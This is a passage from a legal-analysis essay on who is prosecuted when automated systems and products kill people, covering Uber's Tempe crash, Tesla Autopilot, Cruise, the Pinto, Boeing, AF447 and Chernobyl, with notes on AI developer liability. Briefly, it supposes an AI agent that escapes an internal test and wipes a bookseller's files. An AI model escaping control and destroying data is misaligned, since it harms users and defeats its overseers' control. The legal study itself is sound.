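People are very bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and notes that it increases as the machine improves. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. A camera in each car recorded the operator and could have shown whether they were paying attention, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, then retrained nine and fired the other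 nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Those recordings resemble the unread logs in the laboratory example, because Uber already had the evidence and only had to review it.

The group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Five days before Herzberg died, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operation, wrote to executives and lawyers warning that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). He also criticised the safety drivers' conduct and training, and asked the company to put a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

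Miller's figure is hard to reconcile with the company's records. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's. Miller may have included minor damage and accidents that happened during manual driving. His email is therefore better evidence that executives knew supervision was weak than that they knew the software was likely to kill someone.

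The camera showed Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the first lap she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, on the stretch of road where Herzberg later died. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. Her last glance down began about six seconds before the impact and ended one second before it.

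### Why Arizona did not charge Uber

The Maricopa County prosecutors responsible for Tempe had a conflict of interest because they had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign (Jones Day, 2019), so they sent the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a one-page letter, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat could have seen.

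Once Uber was cleared, Maricopa prosecutors no longer had a conflict of interest, so Polk returned the case to them and they charged Vasquez. Vasquez's best argument was that Uber was to blame, but she had to make it against an office that had earlier given up the case because of its ties to Uber.

We can only infer Polk's reasons from Arizona law. Under the statute in Counsel Stack's *Negligent homicide; classification* (2026), a person commits negligent homicide by causing a death with criminal negligence. A company is harder to convict. According to the Arizona Legislature's *13-305. Criminal liability of enterprises; definitions*, a company generally commits an offence of this seriousness if it fails to perform a specific duty imposed by law, or if its directors or a senior manager engaged in the criminal conduct, authorised it or "recklessly tolerated" it.

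The first route yielded little because Arizona had imposed hardly any duties on companies that tested self-driving cars. If somebody was in the car, the governor's order only required the developer to follow existing laws, and the developer did not have to apply for permission. The second route required a senior person whose own conduct was bad enough to prosecute, but the conduct was spread across several groups. Engineers had suppressed the braking, the operations side had removed the second operator, and supervisors had not watched the recordings.

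These obstacles could have been overcome. In 2001 two men died in an underground sewage tank in Yuma, Arizona, after breathing hydrogen sulfide, and a jury convicted the company that owned the tank of negligent homicide. In *State v. Far West Water & Sewer Inc*, Judge Weisberg (2010) upheld the conviction and $1.77 million in fines and penalties. The court rejected the company's argument that workplace-safety law was the only criminal law that applied, and held that the duty behind a homicide charge can come from the common law. By the same reasoning, the lack of detailed rules for testing self-driving cars would not by itself have protected Uber.

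Arizona also prosecuted a foreperson and the president of that company. The foreperson pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Weisberg upheld the president's convictions for negligent homicide and endangerment in *State v. Weidman*.

But the sewer company's failings were worse than Uber's. The court called its safety programme "virtually non-existent" (Arizona Attorney General, 2010). The company had not given its workers the required training and had no means of rescuing anyone from the tank. Uber trained its operators for at least three weeks, partly on a closed course with motorised dummies, and dismissed some of those it caught using phones. A jury could have found Uber careless without finding the gross deviation that criminal negligence requires. Even the sewer company's jury acquitted it of manslaughter, which in Arizona requires recklessness.

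Uber's lawyers would also have argued that Vasquez caused the death by watching television. That argument seems weaker, because a distracted operator was part of the risk Uber had to guard against. The second operator and the cameras were useful because a safety driver might stop watching the road, and Uber had caught 18 people on their phones.

It is harder to prove that a particular precaution would have saved Herzberg. A second operator might have been looking at the tablet. The simulations and the track test make a stronger case for Volvo's automatic braking, but Uber had a technical reason for disabling it, which was radar interference. Uber solved that problem before it resumed testing in December 2018, mainly by changing the frequency of its own radars, so the precaution was feasible, though it took time.

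Polk's phrase "no basis" therefore looks too strong. Prosecutors could have argued that Uber's managers should have noticed a serious risk of death and could have reduced it with little effort, for example by watching a sample of the recordings every week. It is much more doubtful that a jury would have convicted. Polk also decided eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety organisation. Her decision not to prosecute was defensible, but she gave no reasons for it, so other developers learned nothing about where the legal limit was.

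A civil judgment might have set a precedent on liability, but Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death (Fortune, 2018).

### The case against Vasquez

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, which was due to end in July 2026 (Newsday, 2023).

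Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness but not a death, according to Justia's *13-1201. Endangerment; classification* (2023). The plea is odd on paper because Vasquez admitted to a more culpable state of mind than the original charge alleged, but to a less serious harm. Since pleas are negotiated, this is weak evidence of what a jury would have decided.

The evidence of fault was strong. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react, and Vasquez could have braked at any time without waiting for an alarm. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a commentary on the case, questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly when an automated system fails, but Vasquez did not need to respond instantly.

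Her lawyers disputed that she was watching the television show. They said it was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone on her knee. She had told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at that time. In all of these accounts, she was not watching the road. But if Uber expected operators to read messages while the car was moving, the company would bear more of the fault.

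Her lawyer also told the judge that, with only one person in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish makes a more general form of this argument in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which compares the human operator of an automated system to the crumple zone of a car. Just as the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator takes the blame and so protects the system and the company that designed it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447. In such accidents, designers and machines share control with the operators, but the public often holds the nearest human responsible for the whole failure.

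The Tempe crash fits this description. Uber designed a car that would not brake hard in an emergency and relied on one person to watch it for hours, which people do badly. Visual Expert, a human-factors website, even argues that the NTSB contradicted its own analysis when it named the operator's inattention as the probable cause.

The usual reply is that Vasquez had real control and chose not to use it. Putting on a television show at the start of a shift, against a rule one has been taught, is different from letting one's mind wander after an uneventful hour. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez's only job was to watch the road. The NTSB listed Uber's failings as contributing causes, but that doesn't really contradict this argument, because a crash can have several causes.

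This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Vasquez was innocent, but it doesn't address Elish's main concern, because Vasquez's guilt doesn't reduce Uber's. If complacency is as predictable as the research suggests, Uber had more reason than Vasquez to plan for it, because the company could study the behaviour of 254 operators in Tempe and she knew mainly about her own. Prosecutors could have treated the two as jointly responsible, as they did with the sewer company and its managers, but they convicted only Vasquez, who was the easiest to convict.

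### When the car belongs to a customer

Prosecutors have also mostly charged the driver in crashes involving cars on general sale, where the case against the driver is simpler. In December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when the car left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people inside. The charges became public in 2022, and Newsday says the case is believed to be the first felony prosecution of a driver using a partly automated system. Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter and received two years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla.

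Riad and Vasquez both got probation and neither company was charged, even though Tesla had much less control over Riad than Vasquez's employer had over her. Vasquez was carrying out her employer's experiment, and an employer chooses its test drivers, trains them, sets their hours and can watch them at work. Riad was a customer who had bought Tesla's product and been told by the company to stay alert.

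China's courts take a similar view of drivers. In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published a guiding case, which lower courts are expected to follow, about a drunk man who switched on his car's assistance system, fitted a gadget that imitated hands on the wheel, and went to sleep in the passenger seat. The court treated him as the driver and convicted him of dangerous driving, although nobody had died. In March 2025, a crash in Anhui province killed three students in a Xiaomi SU7 that had been using driver assistance until seconds before it hit a barrier. In response, the government tightened its rules on how carmakers test and advertise these systems, but it does not appear to have prosecuted Xiaomi.

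A driver cannot be at fault if he is unconscious. In 2012 a man had a stroke at the wheel as he approached a village near Aschaffenburg in Germany. His car would probably have run off the road, but its lane-keeping system steered it back, and it continued into the village at speed. It killed a young woman and her child. The driver could not have prevented this once he had lost consciousness, so the remaining candidates were the people who had designed and sold the system. (German criminal law applies only to individuals, though companies can face regulatory fines.)

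Nobody was convicted, which is notable because Germany punishes even ordinary negligence when someone dies. Eric Hilgendorf, a German criminal lawyer, analyses the case through the doctrine of permitted risk. The manufacturer could foresee that some driver would one day collapse while the system was on. But lane-keeping prevents many more accidents than it causes, so the manufacturer may sell the system if it has taken all reasonable steps to reduce the remaining danger.

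The doctrine would have given Uber much less protection. Its software was an unfinished prototype that had not yet made anyone safer, and some of the danger was avoidable. The standard for carmakers has also risen since 2012. Many newer cars stop by themselves if the driver no longer responds, so a manufacturer that left out such a function today would find that harder to justify.

### Sharing the blame in a civil court

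A civil jury can divide responsibility between a driver and a company. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured.

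In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. The jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla had blamed the driver, McGee, who was pressing the accelerator. The jury agreed that he was mostly at fault, but also found that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately.

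This was a civil finding, so it does not make Tesla guilty of a crime. The claimants had a lower standard of proof to meet and did not have to identify a guilty manager, and a criminal court cannot find a defendant 33% guilty. Still, the verdict shows that jurors are willing to hold a company partly responsible for a crash that its customer could easily have avoided. A jury in Tempe might well have divided responsibility between Uber and Vasquez if the family's claim had gone to trial.

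The verdict may not survive Tesla's appeal, which was still pending in August 2026. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objected that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.

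### Cruise and the false report

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was the only developer to face a criminal charge over a self-driving crash, and the charge concerned its paperwork. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi also hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the type of collision, and the taxi started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

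Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator. Its report left out the dragging, although employees already knew about it. In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged the company with providing a false record to influence a federal investigation. Cruise admitted this and entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would later drop the charge if the company paid $500,000 and complied with the terms for three years.

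The car in San Francisco had no safety driver to charge, and prosecutors did not charge Cruise's engineers. They chose an offence they could prove from a single document and what employees knew when they sent it. To prosecute the driving itself, they would have had to show that somebody's design choices fell far below a reasonable standard, for software that had encountered an unusual situation. Similarly, the family of the hospital patient in the earlier example might see the laboratory convicted of lying about the escape but not of letting it happen.

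### Testing on public roads

The pattern so far has much to do with how long courts have dealt with drivers. Traffic law requires drivers to watch the road, and jurors know what that involves. When Herzberg died, no comparable rule specified how many operators a developer must put in a test car, how often it must check on them, or when its software must brake. Prosecutors who wanted to charge a developer had to work out the standard first and then prove a gross departure from it. Some legislatures have since begun to change who is legally responsible for an automated car's driving.

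The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before each testing programme, with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and have experts review the applications. Such a plan would reduce the danger and make a later prosecution easier. If a company promised to keep two people in each car and then removed one to run more cars, a prosecutor could compare its conduct with its promise.

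Even without such rules, a developer who repeated Uber's test today would be in a weaker position than Uber was. When Uber resumed testing, it put two operators in each car, installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, kept the Volvo's emergency braking switched on, and drove no faster than 25 mph. A jury could compare a later test with these measures, and the NTSB's report makes it hard for any developer to claim it did not know its safety drivers might stop watching.

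## When has a dangerous product made its maker a criminal?

Uber was operating its own car when the car killed Elaine Herzberg. Product injuries usually happen months or years after the sale, when a customer is using the product. Civil courts often make the manufacturer pay, but criminal convictions are rare and mostly concern what the company did once it knew of the danger.

### What makes a product defective

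American courts distinguish manufacturing defects, such as a missing bolt in one car, from design defects, which every copy shares. A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn people about its dangers. Software has few manufacturing defects, so a claim over an AI system would usually be about its design or warnings.

The American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product liability calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. In practice, the lawyers argue over something like the Hand formula applied to a single component, and count any loss of performance against the alternative. The alternative must have been feasible when the company sold the product, a limit lawyers call the state of the art. European law similarly excuses a producer in most countries if the scientific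 knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

California law is harder on manufacturers. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or she can show that the design caused her injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A finding of defect is weak evidence of criminal fault, because the jury judges the product with hindsight and may find it defective even though the company took reasonable care.

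Liability for failing to warn depends more on what the company could have known. In Indiana, for example, a product is defective if the seller fails to give a reasonable warning of a danger that it could have given with reasonable diligence, according to Reminger's *Indiana Products Liability*. Many American courts also expect a company to warn customers about dangers it discovers after the sale, but they seldom require a recall unless a regulator has ordered one.

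These rules cover products on the market. An agent that escapes from an internal test is not on the market, so the hospital patient's family would have to rely mainly on ordinary negligence. The law on released software is becoming clearer, at least in the European Union, where a new directive counts software as a product if the developer puts it on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers destroyed data only if the owner did not use it professionally, so the bookseller whose customer files were wiped would get nothing under it.

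### Punitive damages

Compensation repays the victim's loss. If the defendant's conduct was bad enough, American juries can add punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter others. The best-known example concerns the Ford Pinto, a small car that Ford hurriedly developed to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000.

In May 1972 Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a larger Ford hit it from behind at 28 to 37 mph. The fuel tank burst and the car filled with flames. Gray died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns over his whole body. A jury awarded him $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and Judge Tamura (1981) upheld the reduced award in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*.

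The Pinto's fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, with exposed bolt heads in front of it and nine or ten inches of space to absorb a crash. In Ford's own tests, prototypes hit from behind at 21 mph leaked fuel. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe in a collision like Gray's. The engineers had sent the test results to the executives who approved the car. Harley Copp, who had been in charge of the crash tests, testified that top management went ahead to save money.

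(Ford's famous $137 million calculation was not about this defect. Ford prepared it for the federal regulator, and it concerned fuel leaks when vehicles roll over, across 12.5 million American cars and light trucks.)

Punitive damages in California required malice, which Ford argued meant an intention to injure. The court held that conscious disregard of the probability of injury was enough. This standard is very close to recklessness, but the jury needed to find it only on the balance of probabilities. The court also rejected Ford's arguments from the constitutional rules against retroactive punishment and double jeopardy, because those rules apply only to criminal cases.

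Tamura reasoned that civil courts should be able to punish a manufacturer because it may find compensating victims cheaper than fixing the defect, and the largest federal penalty for a series of safety violations was then $800,000. Still, the reduced award of $3.5 million was only about 0.05% of Ford's net worth (the percentage in the opinion is roughly ten times too small). California has since required clear and convincing evidence of malice. The United States Supreme Court now rarely accepts punitive damages of ten times the compensation or more, and Grimshaw's original award was about fifty times his compensation.

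### The Pinto in a criminal court

On 10 August 1978 a van hit a 1973 Ford Pinto from behind on a highway near Goshen, Indiana. Judy Ulrich, her sister Lyn and their cousin Donna, all teenagers, burned to death. *Redefining Corporate Crime* (Maakestad, 1987) recounts that a grand jury voted unanimously to indict Ford instead of the van's driver. *Corporate Homicide* dates the main charges, three counts of reckless homicide, to 13 September. Ford faced a maximum fine of $30,000 and reportedly spent more than $1 million on its defence. The prosecutor, Michael Cosentino, had a trial budget of $20,000, according to Pulaski History's *Ford Pinto Trial 45 Years Later* (2025).

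Indiana did not allow such charges against corporations until 1977, as WRTV's *1980* (2020) explains, and by then the car was four years old. A state cannot punish conduct that was not a crime at the time, so Cosentino had to base the case on Ford's later failure to warn the owners or repair their cars.

*The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (Waters, 2017) reports that the judge limited the question of recklessness to a period of 41 days. Waters counts the days from Ford's announcement of a recall, but Ford announced it on 9 June, 62 days before the crash. The figure fits 1 July better, when an amended version of Indiana's homicide statute took effect. Either way, Ford had already promised to recall 1.5 million cars, and the jury had to decide whether it was criminally slow in doing so. The family's recall notice arrived in February 1979, six months after the girls died.

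The jurors in Indiana also saw less of the evidence than those in California. Judge Harold Staffeldt excluded Ford's crash tests on Pintos built before the 1973 model because the design had changed. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Judge in Pinto crash case admits making key errors*, he said in open court in February 1980 that he had admitted evidence he should have kept out, then refused to admit documents that Cosentino considered crucial.

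The prosecution argued that the van was going only about 15 mph faster than the Pinto. Ford's first witness, a hospital orderly, testified that Judy Ulrich had told him before she died that she had stopped to pick up her gas cap. The van was travelling at about 50 mph, so if the Pinto was standing still, a better tank might not have saved anyone. Ford also called a former head of the federal safety regulator, who said that the 1973 Pinto was no more likely to catch fire than other small cars of that year. Birsch, in *Ford Pinto Case*, attributes the acquittal to the speed of the crash.

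The jury first voted eight to four for acquittal, and on 13 March 1980 it acquitted Ford unanimously. Some jurors said they thought the car was unsafe or the company was negligent, but they did not think Ford had committed a crime. *Ford Pinto Case and Beyond* (Cullen, Maakestad and Cavender, 1984) uses the case to show how much power a large corporation has to avoid conviction. Ford's resources must have helped, but the 41 days and the speed of the van would have given a poorer defendant a good chance of acquittal too.

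The law professor Richard Epstein thought that Cosentino should never have brought the case. In *Is Pinto a Criminal?*, Epstein (1980) points out that civil courts expect manufacturers to weigh the cost of a precaution against the injuries it would prevent. A company that does so knows that some customers will die who would have survived in a more expensive car, but in his view that knowledge alone does not make the company reckless. He concludes that prosecutors should have to prove that people at Ford believed the car was unreasonably dangerous. The engineer in charge of the Pinto denied this, and Ford's engineers let their families drive it.

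Epstein is right about balancing as such, but goes too far in suggesting that an honest mistake in the calculation can never be criminal. The jury decides whether a known risk was justified, so a company that honestly valued its customers' lives at $100 each would still be reckless. Epstein's own example depends heavily on the value placed on a life. Epstein writes that leaving a $10 part out of 20 million cars was the right decision if 180 deaths and as many injuries cost less than $200 million. American regulators now value a life at more than $13 million, and at that value a carmaker should fit the part, even after adjusting its price for inflation.

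The argument also has less force against a charge of failing to warn, because a warning costs little. Ford would have said that it took time to see the pattern. Denny Gioia, who ran its recall office in the early 1970s, told Corporate Crime Reporter in *Penn State's Denny Gioia and The Homicide Prosecution Of Ford Motor Company* that he was used to getting 25 to 50 reports before recommending a recall, and that the file on Pinto fires "never got big". He considers both the prosecution and the acquittal justified.

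### The leather spray managers

Ten years later, Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld convictions on much the same theory. From late 1980, people who had used a company's leather sprays reported coughing, breathlessness and fever, and some became dangerously ill. The company looked for a fault and changed the recipe, but the reports continued. When its managers met to discuss them on 12 May 1981, the chief chemist said that tests had found nothing toxic. The managers decided to keep selling the sprays with better warnings, and to order a recall only if further tests revealed an actual defect. More customers fell ill. The company withdrew the sprays in 1983, after the authorities intervened.

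The court held the managers guilty of negligent bodily injury for failing to order a recall earlier. For later injuries, it held them guilty of dangerous bodily injury, an intentional crime, because after the meeting they knew the sprays could injure people and accepted that this would happen again. In German law, this is conditional intent.

Nobody established which ingredient was harmful. The court considered it enough that the sprays had caused the injuries and that the evidence ruled out other causes. Some German scholars objected to convicting anyone on an unexplained mechanism, but the managers' position would have let them sell a product for as long as nobody understood why it made people ill. AI developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does, and under this judgment that would not excuse them for ignoring reliable reports of harm.

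The court also rejected the defence that a single manager could not have changed the decision because the others would have outvoted him. Each manager had to do what he could to bring about a recall. This duty came from putting a dangerous product on the market, even if nobody had been careless when it was first sold. An American prosecutor would find it harder to establish such a duty.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

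In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. On both flights, false readings from a single sensor caused the flight-control software, called MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. American prosecutors never charged Boeing with a crime for choosing a design that relied on one sensor.

Prosecutors charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States. Two of its technical pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration about when the MCAS flight-control system could operate, so the regulator left the system out of its report on pilot training, and the pilots' manuals didn't explain it. Boeing entered a deferred prosecution agreement worth $2.5 billion, made up of $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal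 penalty of $243.6 million. Judge Reed O'Connor later wrote that Boeing's crime "may properly be considered the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history".

In May 2024, four months after a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by not running a proper compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the deal, partly over how the parties would choose an independent monitor. In 2025 prosecutors settled for $1.1 billion in penalties, compensation and safety spending, without a conviction. O'Connor thought the settlement did not hold Boeing to account, but he saw no legal basis for refusing it and dismissed the charge that November.

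Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft, was the only person to stand trial. Prosecutors had a message from 2016 in which Forkner told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He had just found MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator, which he had not expected. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change and that the company was using him as a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him of wire fraud after deliberating for less than two hours. Boeing had already admitted that its pilots deceived the regulator, but the admission did not bind Forkner.

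### Air France 447

French prosecutors charged Air France and Airbus with the deaths themselves. On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus flew into a storm over the Atlantic, and ice probably blocked the pitot tubes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot switched off, the crew reacted wrongly, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea with 228 people aboard. Air France had known about the icing problem but put off replacing the tubes while it waited for recommendations from Airbus, according to razomua.media's *17 years after AF447 disaster* (2026).

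A Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023 because prosecutors had not proved a direct causal link between their conduct and the 2009 crash of AF447. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and found them "solely and entirely responsible", as DW reports in *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). The judges called the crash a "foretold catastrophe" that the companies could have prevented by dealing sooner with the icing and with gaps in pilot training, according to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*. Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000 and said it would appeal.

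The word "solely" is striking because investigators had also criticised the crew. Elish uses the crew as an example of a moral crumple zone. The conviction is a less useful precedent for England or the United States, because in France a company can commit manslaughter through ordinary negligence.

### Three carmakers

American prosecutors treated carmakers much as they treated Boeing. They brought fraud charges over what the companies had said about a defect, and left the defect itself to the civil courts.

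| Company | Conduct | Charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | Told the public that it had fixed the cause of unintended acceleration, while hiding a second cause, pedals that stuck | Wire fraud (2014) | Deferred prosecution agreement and $1.2 billion; court dismissed the charge in 2017 |
| General Motors | Hid from the regulator an ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags; its own compensation fund accepted 124 death claims | Wire fraud and concealing facts from the government (2015) | Deferred prosecution agreement and $900 million; court dismissed the charges in 2018 |
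| Takata | Gave carmakers false test data for airbag inflators that could explode | Wire fraud (2017) | Guilty plea and $1 billion, mostly compensation for carmakers; prosecutors charged three executives, but none stood trial |

When Preet Bharara, the federal prosecutor in New York, announced the General Motors settlement, he explained that no federal statute made it a crime simply to sell a car with a deadly defect, so the prosecutors had to find a lie. He contrasted cars with food and drugs, where Congress had made it an offence to sell a dangerous product even innocently.

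### Managers who did not know

Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company commits a misdemeanour by shipping contaminated or mislabelled food, drugs or medical devices, even if nobody there was at fault. The Supreme Court has extended that liability to senior managers, a rule called the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a small company in Buffalo bought drugs from manufacturers and sold them under its own label, but some of the drugs did not match the label. The jury convicted the general manager, Joseph Dotterweich, though there was no evidence that he knew. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. It reasoned that customers cannot protect themselves against a bad drug, so Congress could place the risk on a manager who at least had the chance to find out.

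*United States v. Park* (1975) applied this to a much larger business. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rats in a Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and wrote to Park in January 1972 about another infestation, in Baltimore. Park left the problem to subordinates he trusted, but two months later the inspectors found rodents there again. Park was fined $250. The Supreme Court held that the prosecution need only show that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. An officer can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

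A first offence under the doctrine carries at most a year in prison, and jail is unusual. Two executives of an Iowa egg company received three months each after a salmonella outbreak in 2010, although they had not known the eggs were contaminated. By comparison, Stewart Parnell, who knowingly shipped contaminated peanut products with false test certificates, received 28 years. The doctrine does not apply to homicide or most other crimes. The chief executive of a company that sells an AI diagnostic tool as a medical device could be charged under it, but the head of a company that makes a general-purpose chatbot ordinarily could not.

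### Why concealment is easier to prosecute

Most of these convictions and settlements followed concealment or a failure to act on warnings. One reason is that a company that hides a danger must have known about it, and that knowledge helps prove recklessness. Concealment is also harder to justify than a risky design. Ford could argue that a cheap fuel tank helped people afford a car, but Toyota could not name any public benefit from misleading its customers.

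The pattern also depends on which offences prosecutors can charge. Bharara's office charged General Motors with fraud because it had no statute on dangerous cars, so we can infer little from the charge about whether the concealment was worse than the faulty switch.

Several cases do not fit this pattern. Juries acquitted both Ford, accused in Indiana of failing to act on a known danger, and Forkner, accused of deception. Dotterweich was convicted although he had neither hidden anything nor ignored a warning. Boeing's conduct between the two crashes is perhaps the hardest to fit. After the first crash, the regulator estimated that the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix to MCAS. Boeing told pilots how to respond and started to rewrite the software, but the aircraft kept flying for more than four months, until the second crash. No American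 prosecutor has charged anyone over the decision to keep it flying.

*Grimshaw* also makes it harder to separate a design choice from a failure to act on a warning. Ford had warning from its crash tests before it sold any Pintos, and this turned an ordinary dispute about a fuel tank into a finding of malice. An AI developer that tests a model for dangerous behaviour, gets a bad result and releases the model unchanged would be in a similar position. It could not safely avoid the problem by skipping the tests. Even Epstein accepts that a carmaker would be reckless if it refused, out of indifference, to test its cars and they then exploded.

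A court would probably also give an AI developer less time to react than a carmaker. Ford had to reach the owners of 1.5 million cars, while a developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off the same day. But a developer that has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, cannot take them back and can only warn users.

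## When are engineers punished for a design or a test?

When a reactor, a building or an experiment kills people, investigators can often name the engineer or manager who made the fatal decision, but that person seldom goes to prison. Of the six cases compared here, only the Chernobyl disaster led to convictions, and later findings weakened the case against the engineer who ran the test.

### The Chernobyl test

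In the early hours of 26 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing a safety measure. If the plant lost outside power, its cooling pumps would need electricity for about a minute until the diesel generators took over. The staff wanted to find out whether a turbine could supply that electricity as it slowed down. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer, was in charge of the test.

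The plan called for at least 700 megawatts of thermal power. The test started hours late because the grid needed electricity, so a shift that had just come on ran it. The reactor's power then dropped almost to zero, and the operators could raise it only to 200 megawatts, by withdrawing most of the control rods. The rules required a shutdown if the core had the equivalent of fewer than 15 rods in it. It had the equivalent of about eight, but the test went ahead. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded. By that August the Soviet authorities had counted 31 deaths and evacuated 135,000 people, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*.

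In July 1987 a Soviet court convicted Dyatlov along with the Chernobyl plant's director, its chief engineer and three others. It sentenced him to ten years in prison for breaching safety rules, and the authorities released him in 1990 because he was ill.

The reactor had a design flaw, although the court had treated it as a sound machine that its operators had misused. Its control rods had graphite sections that pushed water out of the core as the rods went in. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so shutting down the reactor with most rods withdrawn could briefly increase the power. Engineers had measured this effect at a plant in Lithuania in 1983, but the designers did not correct it in time. In 1992 safety advisers to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, shifted the emphasis of their findings from the operators to the design of the rods and safety systems. Chornobyl NPP's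 *Reasons and scale of the accident*, on the plant's website, adds that the designers had departed from safety rules already in force.

Dyatlov later wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that nothing in the reactor's documents warned of this danger. The staff thought the 15-rod limit was meant to keep the power even across the core.

Dyatlov still let a test continue outside its plan when the rules required a shutdown, and a court could reasonably call that negligent. But the Model Penal Code generally requires the harm to be within the risk the defendant should have seen. A careful operator might have expected damaged fuel, but hardly an explosion set off by the emergency button. The designers had much better warning but were never put on trial.

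### The Fukushima estimate

The managers of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had an estimate of the danger. In 2002 a government research body concluded that a large tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, with a chance of about 20% within 30 years. In 2008 a contractor for the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), used that assessment to calculate a wave of 15.707 metres at the plant, where the main buildings stood ten metres above the harbour's reference level.

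Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, decided to ask a society of civil engineers to study the question before the company built any defences. That August, he told his superior, Ichiro Takekuro. TEPCO did not give the estimate to the regulator until 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami flooded the site and cut the power to the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

Public prosecutors declined to bring charges, but a citizens' panel twice voted to override them. Court-appointed lawyers then prosecuted Muto, Takekuro and the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, for professional negligence causing death and injury. Newsday reports that the dead were 44 elderly patients whose health failed during or after the evacuation. Katsumata died before the case ended.

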